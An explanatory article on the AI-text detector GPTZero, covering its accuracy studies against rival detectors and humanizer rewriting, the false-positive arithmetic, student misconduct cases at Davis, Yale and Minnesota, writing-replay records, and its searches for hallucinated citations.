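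Jabarian and Imas used StealthGPT, a humanizer, to rewrite every AI passage in their collection. GPTZero had caught nearly all of the original passages, but it missed more than half of the rewritten ones in 18 of the 24 combinations of genre and model. Pangram's results barely changed. Half a year later, Adam and colleagues, writing for GPTZero, reported that GPTZero outperformed Pangram on 1,000 AI texts they had collected, which various paraphrasing methods and nine commercial rewriting services had altered. GPTZero's recall was 93.5%, compared with 49.7% for Pangram.

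| Share of altered AI texts missed | Jabarian and Imas (2025), StealthGPT only | Adam and colleagues (2026), many methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 26–77% | 6.5% |
| Originality.ai | 2–21% | 42.7% |
| Pangram | 0–5% | 50.3% |

Both results could be right. Adam and colleagues tested version 4.1b of GPTZero, which is newer than any version Jabarian and Imas could have used, and the company had good reason to work on a weakness that an outside test had just exposed. The two studies also used different altered texts, and Pangram may be good at detecting text altered by StealthGPT but bad at detecting the output of some of the other services.

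But GPTZero's test also favoured GPTZero. Adam and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier on output from the rewriting services listed in their appendix, including StealthGPT, and the services in the test come from the same list. The classifier had therefore been trained on these services' ways of rewriting, though the test texts themselves may all have been new. Nothing in the paper indicates that Pangram or Originality.ai had been trained on output from the same services. The 93.5% is a fair estimate of how GPTZero performs against humanizers included in its training, but it could do much worse against a new one.

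Another weakness of the paper is that its main text and appendix describe different test data. The main text describes five collections, each with 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts. The AI texts came from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. GPTZero's recall on these collections ranged from 97.4% to 99.7%, with false-positive rates below 1%. The appendix on datasets describes smaller and older collections, such as 200 essays with the AI examples partly from Dolly, a model from 2023. The appendix is most likely left over from an earlier draft. Until GPTZero corrects it, outsiders can't be sure which texts produced the published figures. Adam and colleagues themselves warn that the lack of standard test sets in this field encourages cherry-picking.

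Their own figures show no real difference between the products on student essays, the kind of writing that matters most to GPTZero's first customers. GPTZero caught 99.7% of the AI essays, Pangram 99.8% and Originality.ai 99.2%. GPTZero's lead came from other kinds of writing, especially product reviews, where it caught 98.3% and Pangram caught 88.8%.

Epoch AI, an independent tester, tried to evade detection without using a humanizer. It showed each model five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. GPTZero missed 32 of the 297 imitations, about the same as Pangram, which missed 30. Scientific writing was by far the hardest genre to detect. GPTZero missed 24 of 99 scientific passages but only 2 of 99 stories, and it missed 12 of the 33 scientific passages generated by Gemini. A student with a few of her old essays could use the same method with any chatbot,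 though Epoch AI did not test imitations of student writing.

### Version 5.0 and its bounty

In November 2026 GPTZero released version 5.0 and claimed a false-positive rate below 1 in 50,000 (0.002%) for "essay-length texts". The company had earlier promised a rate of no more than 1%, and had reported 0.24% in its own comparison with Copyleaks and Originality.ai on 3,000 texts. GPTZero also says that 5.0 was the most accurate detector on 9 of 11 major benchmarks, ahead of Pangram 4.

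To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 1 in 50,000, a tester would need to run about 150,000 human-written texts without a single false positive. GPTZero may well have that many, since its training database holds millions of documents, but its announcement does not describe the test. The term "essay-length" also doesn't specify the kind of text. If most of the texts were news articles, the figure would be a poor estimate of the false positive rate on homework.

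Alongside the release, GPTZero offered $1,000 to the first person to find a human-written text that 5.0 classifies as AI. The text must have at least 750 consecutive words and date from 2020 or earlier, with proof such as an archived web page. GPTZero must score it as 75% AI or more. Mixed verdicts, machine translations and "trick passages" do not count. A second offer pays $100 for each published human-written text of at least 300 words that GPTZero wrongly flags, under otherwise similar conditions.

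The company deserves credit for paying people to find its mistakes, and a winning entry would be informative. An unclaimed prize would be much less informative. If the claimed rate is correct, a searcher would have to check about 50,000 texts to expect one false positive. That would cost roughly $5,000 at the API prices that Jabarian and Imas recorded in 2025, although GPTZero offers free credits to researchers. The conditions also exclude most of the cases that worry students. A 500-word essay that a student wrote last year and never published qualifies for neither prize, and a false verdict of Mixed could get her into trouble as easily as a false verdict of AI.

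Epoch AI's test and Whitcomb's post, which GPTZero cites as showing that it beat Pangram on edited writing, both came before the release. GPTZero also cites a study of novels in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative* (Chakrabarty, 2026). Tuhin Chakrabarty, who studies AI writing, posted it on 17 November after a series of scandals over AI in books. Several of the accused authors were Black, and some commentators had blamed racially biased detectors. According to GPTZero, he ran 187 books by African and diaspora authors, published between 2000 and 2026, through both detectors. GPTZero scored every book 0.0% AI, and Pangram scored only one above 1%.

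This is good evidence against the charge as the commentators made it. If GPTZero treated African literary prose as machine-like, it would have flagged some of those 187 books. Chakrabarty goes further and calls it "ludicrous" to say in 2026 that detectors are biased against non-native writers. He suggests that Liang and colleagues' findings predate GPTZero, but it was one of the seven detectors they tested. He also argues that a racist detector would flag most if not all African books, but a detector that wrongly flagged 3% of one group's essays and 1% of another's would also be biased, and very few people would notice.

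Novels are also among the easiest human writing for a detector to recognise. A novel provides tens of thousands of words, and a professional author has usually spent years developing a style that an editor then helped to sharpen. Many African novelists have written in English all their lives. Liang and colleagues studied short essays that English learners with a limited vocabulary wrote in answer to a set exam question. A detector could classify all 187 novels correctly and still flag some of those essays as AI-generated.

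## What happened when the detector was used

In 2023 GPTZero labelled the US Constitution as AI-written. In July of that year, Tian told Ars Technica that the Constitution appears so often in language models' training data that many of them learn to generate similar text (the AI Incident Database has a copy of the article). GPTZero still relied on perplexity then, so it classified such predictable text as AI-written. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (Schneier, 2023) quotes OpenAI's admission that its own detector had labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-written.

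The Constitution example proves that predictable wording is not a sure sign of machine writing. It doesn't show how often a detector flags ordinary essays, because those don't appear thousands of times in a model's training data as the Constitution does. The example is also out of date. GPTZero no longer uses perplexity, and the company has presumably checked that version 5.0 classifies the Constitution as human-written, since the document seems to meet the conditions for the $1,000 bounty on that version.

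### Three accusations

In 2023, William Quarterman, a senior at the University of California, Davis, checked his grade on a take-home history midterm and found a zero and an accusation that he had used ChatGPT. According to USA Today's account of the school records, quoted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *AI at Davis* (2023), the professor noticed that Quarterman's answers bore "little resemblance to the questions" and then ran them through detectors, including GPTZero.

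Quarterman had written the exam in Google Docs, whose time-stamped edit history showed him composing the answer over two or three hours. His family also found that the professor's detector flagged Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech and parts of Genesis, according to Tech & Learning's *He Was Falsely Accused of Using AI*. Those texts are as widely copied as the Constitution, so the detector's errors on them are weak evidence about a student's exam, and the edit history was much better evidence. The university cleared him, and he graduated on time. In Mollenkamp's *How Does a Tool That Detects Cheating With ChatGPT* (2023), academic-integrity specialists caution that a dropped charge means only that nobody proved misconduct. That is true in general, but hours of recorded drafting make it hard to doubt Quarterman. His father was also a lawyer, and Quarterman thought an international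 or first-generation student without such help would have been in a lot of trouble.

Yale's case is harder to judge. In May 2024, Thierry Rignol, a French entrepreneur in the Executive MBA programme, took a four-hour, open-book final that barred the internet and AI tools. He handed in 30 pages, while most students wrote closer to 20. A teaching assistant flagged his exam, and no other among the 72, as possibly AI-written. A professor then ran it through GPTZero, which rated several answers as likely AI, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026). The professor also reported that one answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's, and that Rignol did relatively badly on the question where AI tools helped least. The teachers doubted that anyone could write so much polished text in four hours, but they never tested this.

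GPTZero helped start Yale's case against Rignol, but Yale's stated reason for suspending him was his conduct during the investigation. Yale had asked him repeatedly for the Word file behind his PDF. He had used Apple Pages, but didn't make this clear until his hearing in November. He sent the Pages file an hour later. The committee then asked him to come back with his laptop, and he asked to do so the following week. That evening the committee suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming", without ruling on whether he had used AI. It took up that question only after he appealed, and then gave him an F. Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension* reports that the committee cited strong similarities between his answers and ChatGPT's.

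Rignol sued in February 2025. He alleges discrimination and breach of contract, among other things, and claims that Yale's policies prohibit tools like GPTZero because of their false positives, particularly for non-native speakers. In May 2025 the judge refused to let him return and graduate with his class, because he had not shown that waiting would do him irreparable harm. The ruling did not address the detector's accuracy. In November she paused the exchange of evidence while considering Yale's request to dismiss the suit, as Steele (2025) reported in *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit*. By August 2026 the suit had 13 counts and 125 docket entries and did not appear to be close to trial.

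People disagree about how much GPTZero mattered in the University of Minnesota's expulsion of Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, over an exam he took in August 2024. Four graders suspected AI use in one section. It used an acronym that was not in the preparatory reading, and it resembled ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt. A detector gave that section an 89% likelihood of being AI-generated and other answers less than 30%, according to Minnesota Daily's *Ph.D. student sues UMN, files human rights complaint after AI plagiarism expulsion*. Yang says one professor removed a summary paragraph and some formatting from the ChatGPT answer before showing it to colleagues, but a court filing called those differences trivial.

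*UMN Expels Student for AI Use, Yet Faculty Practices Go Unchecked* (2025), an opinion article in Minding the Campus, identifies the detector as GPTZero and claims that the hearing "relied heavily" on it. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports from the appeal court's opinion that the panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence. The panel credited the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations and Yang's inconsistent testimony. The court's account deserves more weight because the judges reviewed the hearing record. But the university put an AI-probability score into evidence over Yang's objection, and the score may have influenced the panel's five members, who voted unanimously against him.

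A federal court dismissed Yang's suit "without prejudice" in October 2025, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*, so he can file again. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion on 2 February 2026, and some of his other suits were still open that month. The appeal judges considered whether the procedure was fair and whether substantial evidence supported the panel's finding, but did not decide for themselves who wrote the exam.

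### How often a flag is wrong

At Davis and at Yale, a grader was suspicious before anyone used GPTZero. This matters because a flag is more likely to be correct when AI writing is more common among the texts people check.

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays with a detector that has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If a model wrote 100 of the essays, the detector flags 95 of them and 9 of the 900 human essays, so 9 of the 104 flags are wrong. If a model wrote only 10, the same detector flags about 9.5 of them and 9.9 of the 990 human essays, so about half the flags are wrong.

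| | 100 AI essays in 1,000 | 10 AI essays in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 95 | 9.5 |
| Human essays flagged | 9 | 9.9 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 9% | 51% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.6% | 99.0% |

A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that a student used AI by 95, the recall divided by the false-positive rate. If her teacher initially put the probability at 1%, a flag raises it to about 49%, and if the teacher put it at 50%, a flag raises it to about 99%. So a teacher who checks only suspicious essays should get far fewer wrong flags than one who checks everything.

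A detector score strengthens a reader's suspicion only if the two rest on different evidence. Yale's teaching staff remarked on the length and polish of Rignol's exam, and Rignol argues that detectors mistake the formal, structured prose of non-native speakers for AI. If the same formal prose led to both the suspicion and the score, the score adds little. The exam's overlap with ChatGPT's answers is also hard to weigh without comparing those answers with the other 71 exams to see how much overlap is unusual.

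The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, criticised inferring from a detector's average accuracy that its verdict on a particular text is right. She wrote about Pangram after the writer Vauhini Vara accused Simbarashe Kundizeza of using a language model for a story that had won the Caine Prize, but she meant her argument to apply to other detectors too. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, so it depends on the mix of human and AI texts in the test. Bender wants companies to report false positives and false negatives together, and objects to Pangram's "case studies" that give only one.

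The arithmetic supports her, because when the number of AI essays falls from 100 to 10, the detector's accuracy rises slightly, but the share of its flags that are wrong rises from 9% to 51%. In the second case, a program that labelled all 1,000 essays human would also be 99% accurate without detecting any of the AI essays.

But by the same arithmetic, a flag is strong evidence if the false-positive rate is low enough. GPTZero says version 5.0's rate is below 0.03% for all texts and 0.002% for texts over 300 words. In the school with 10 AI essays, about 3% of flags would be wrong at the first rate and about 0.2% at the second. If either rate is accurate, a teacher would be right to take a flag very seriously.

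It is hard to know whether a reported false positive rate applies to a particular student. GPTZero reports no false positives among 914 essays by English learners from the public PERSUADE 2.0 collection. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, in a school of such students where 10 of every 1,000 essays were written by AI, roughly a quarter of flags would be wrong. When Pangram reported zero false positives on essays from the same collection, Bender pointed out that such results often mean something is wrong with the test, for example that the test texts were also in the training data. The same concern applies to GPTZero's result.

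### Adoption and refusal

In October 2023 GPTZero partnered with the American Federation of Teachers, a large US union. The company now says that people at over 3,500 colleges use its detector. That number doesn't distinguish colleges that bought a licence from those where a single lecturer has a free account.

Many universities did not endorse AI detectors. UCLA's policy in 2023 was not to use them because of false positives, and the University of Toronto discouraged its teachers from using them. The University of Minnesota's *What Faculty Should Know About GenAI Detectors* names GPTZero, warns of problems with reliability, bias and privacy, and recommends talking to the student about how she did the work. The university does not centrally support or recommend any detector, but professors can still use one on their own, and a score still reached the hearing in Yang's case. Other colleges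 have connected Turnitin or Pangram to Canvas, so in 2026 how likely a student's work is to be checked depends heavily on her college and her teachers.

GPTZero advises that results "should not be used to punish or as the final verdict". Some defenders of detectors object to the term "false positive" because they see a flag as the start of a conversation. Quarterman's professor gave him a zero and referred him for discipline before talking to him. He later said he wished she had asked him whether he wrote the essay, or had him write it again. GPTZero can't control what every customer does with a score, but it sells to schools knowing that many of them will use the scores in misconduct cases, and a line of advice is a weak safeguard against that.

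### Recording how a text was written

Quarterman cleared himself with a record of his typing, and GPTZero now offers tools for making and reading such records. It launched a browser plug-in in May 2023. Its Chrome extension, Origin, shows AI scores and typing-pattern measurements for documents in Google Docs. In September 2024 the company announced authorship tracking, which lets writers collect and share data on what they copied and pasted, how many people edited the document and how long the editing took. Under GPTZero's bounty rules, a Google Doc with its writing replay, a record of how the document was typed and edited, counts as proof that a text dates from 2020 or earlier. The company didn't exist then, so the replay evidently draws on the edit history that Google already keeps.

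A replay can show hours of false starts and rewritten sentences, which no detector can recover from the finished essay, but it can't show where the words came from. A student can read a chatbot's answer from a second screen and type it in, and software can imitate human typing with pauses and corrections. Steady typing with few changes might arouse suspicion, but a patient cheat can add some. A replay makes cheating slower, and it is probably most useful to honest students who need to defend themselves.

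A writing replay can also make honest students look guilty. If a student drafts on paper or in another program and pastes in the result, the replay shows a long passage appearing all at once. Rignol wrote his exam in Pages and submitted a PDF, so he would have had no Google Docs history to offer.

A student who wants a record of her writing in case she is accused must make it as she writes, which in practice means recording every assignment. Anyone who sees the full record may learn what she deleted, how late at night she works and how slowly she types, and slow typing could suggest a disability. Schools that come to expect these records may also treat a missing one as suspicious.

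The law may give students little help. Yang complained to the state that his university had disclosed his data to ChatGPT and to an outside detector. An administrative judge dismissed the complaint in May 2025, partly because the exam answers in his exhibits did not identify him (Minnesota Office of Administrative Hearings, *Order of Dismissal*, 2025). That reason would not apply to a replay linked to a student's account, which would identify the student.

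### Surveys of published writing

Researchers have also used GPTZero to estimate the amount of AI text in a large collection, where a few mistakes do less harm. The company counts 255 published papers that use it. In one paper the company quotes, Russo Latona and colleagues classified 15.8% of the peer reviews at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 (4,428 of 28,028) as AI-assisted. Almost half of the submissions received at least one such review. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, no more than about 280 of those flags would be wrong, and the share would still be at least about 14.8%.

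False positives matter more when the estimate is small. Brooks and colleagues ran GPTZero and Binoculars on 2,909 new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024 and found that as many as 5% contained significant AI text. At the same 1% false positive rate, about a fifth of those flags could be errors. Fortenbach and colleagues chose their detector more carefully in a 2026 study of ophthalmology papers. GPTZero reports that they compared four products on control articles and chose GPTZero because it performed best. They found likely AI text in 25.7% of the research articles they sampled from 2025, and none of the authors had disclosed it.

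### References that don't exist

GPTZero also looks for hallucinated citations, which are references made up by a language model. A model can produce a plausible title, author list and journal name for a work that does not exist. In January 2026, the company published the results of a search through papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It has also searched submissions to ICLR 2026.

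Accounts of the NeurIPS result differ on what GPTZero counted. Lichtenberg reports more than 100 hallucinated citations, while GPTZero's bounty page refers to "100+ accepted NeurIPS papers with hallucinations". The second claim is larger, because one paper can contain several false references. GPTZero very probably counted citations. The bounty page is a promotional summary from ten months later, and "100 citations in papers" could easily have become "100 papers" in the retelling.

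The company also credits its detector with finding AI hallucinations that the Financial Times covered on its front pages, including in investigations of EY and KPMG, two of the largest accounting firms. These searches advertise a product that GPTZero sells, but readers can check the results without trusting the company by searching for a cited title, following the link or looking up the journal's volume and page. An author who thinks the company has made a mistake can produce the cited work, but has no comparable way to dispute a high AI score, because the classifier is secret and a lower score from a rival detector would only be a second opinion.

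A reference that nobody can find doesn't prove that AI wrote the paper. The work may be an old thesis, or a draft that later appeared under another title. Authors also mistype references and copy faulty ones from other people's bibliographies. Even if a model invented the reference, the author may have written the text herself and asked a chatbot only to fill in the bibliography. And a model can write an entire paper that has a flawless reference list, if someone checked it. If the cited work doesn't exist, the authors cited something they can't have read, which is a fault regardless of who wrote the rest.
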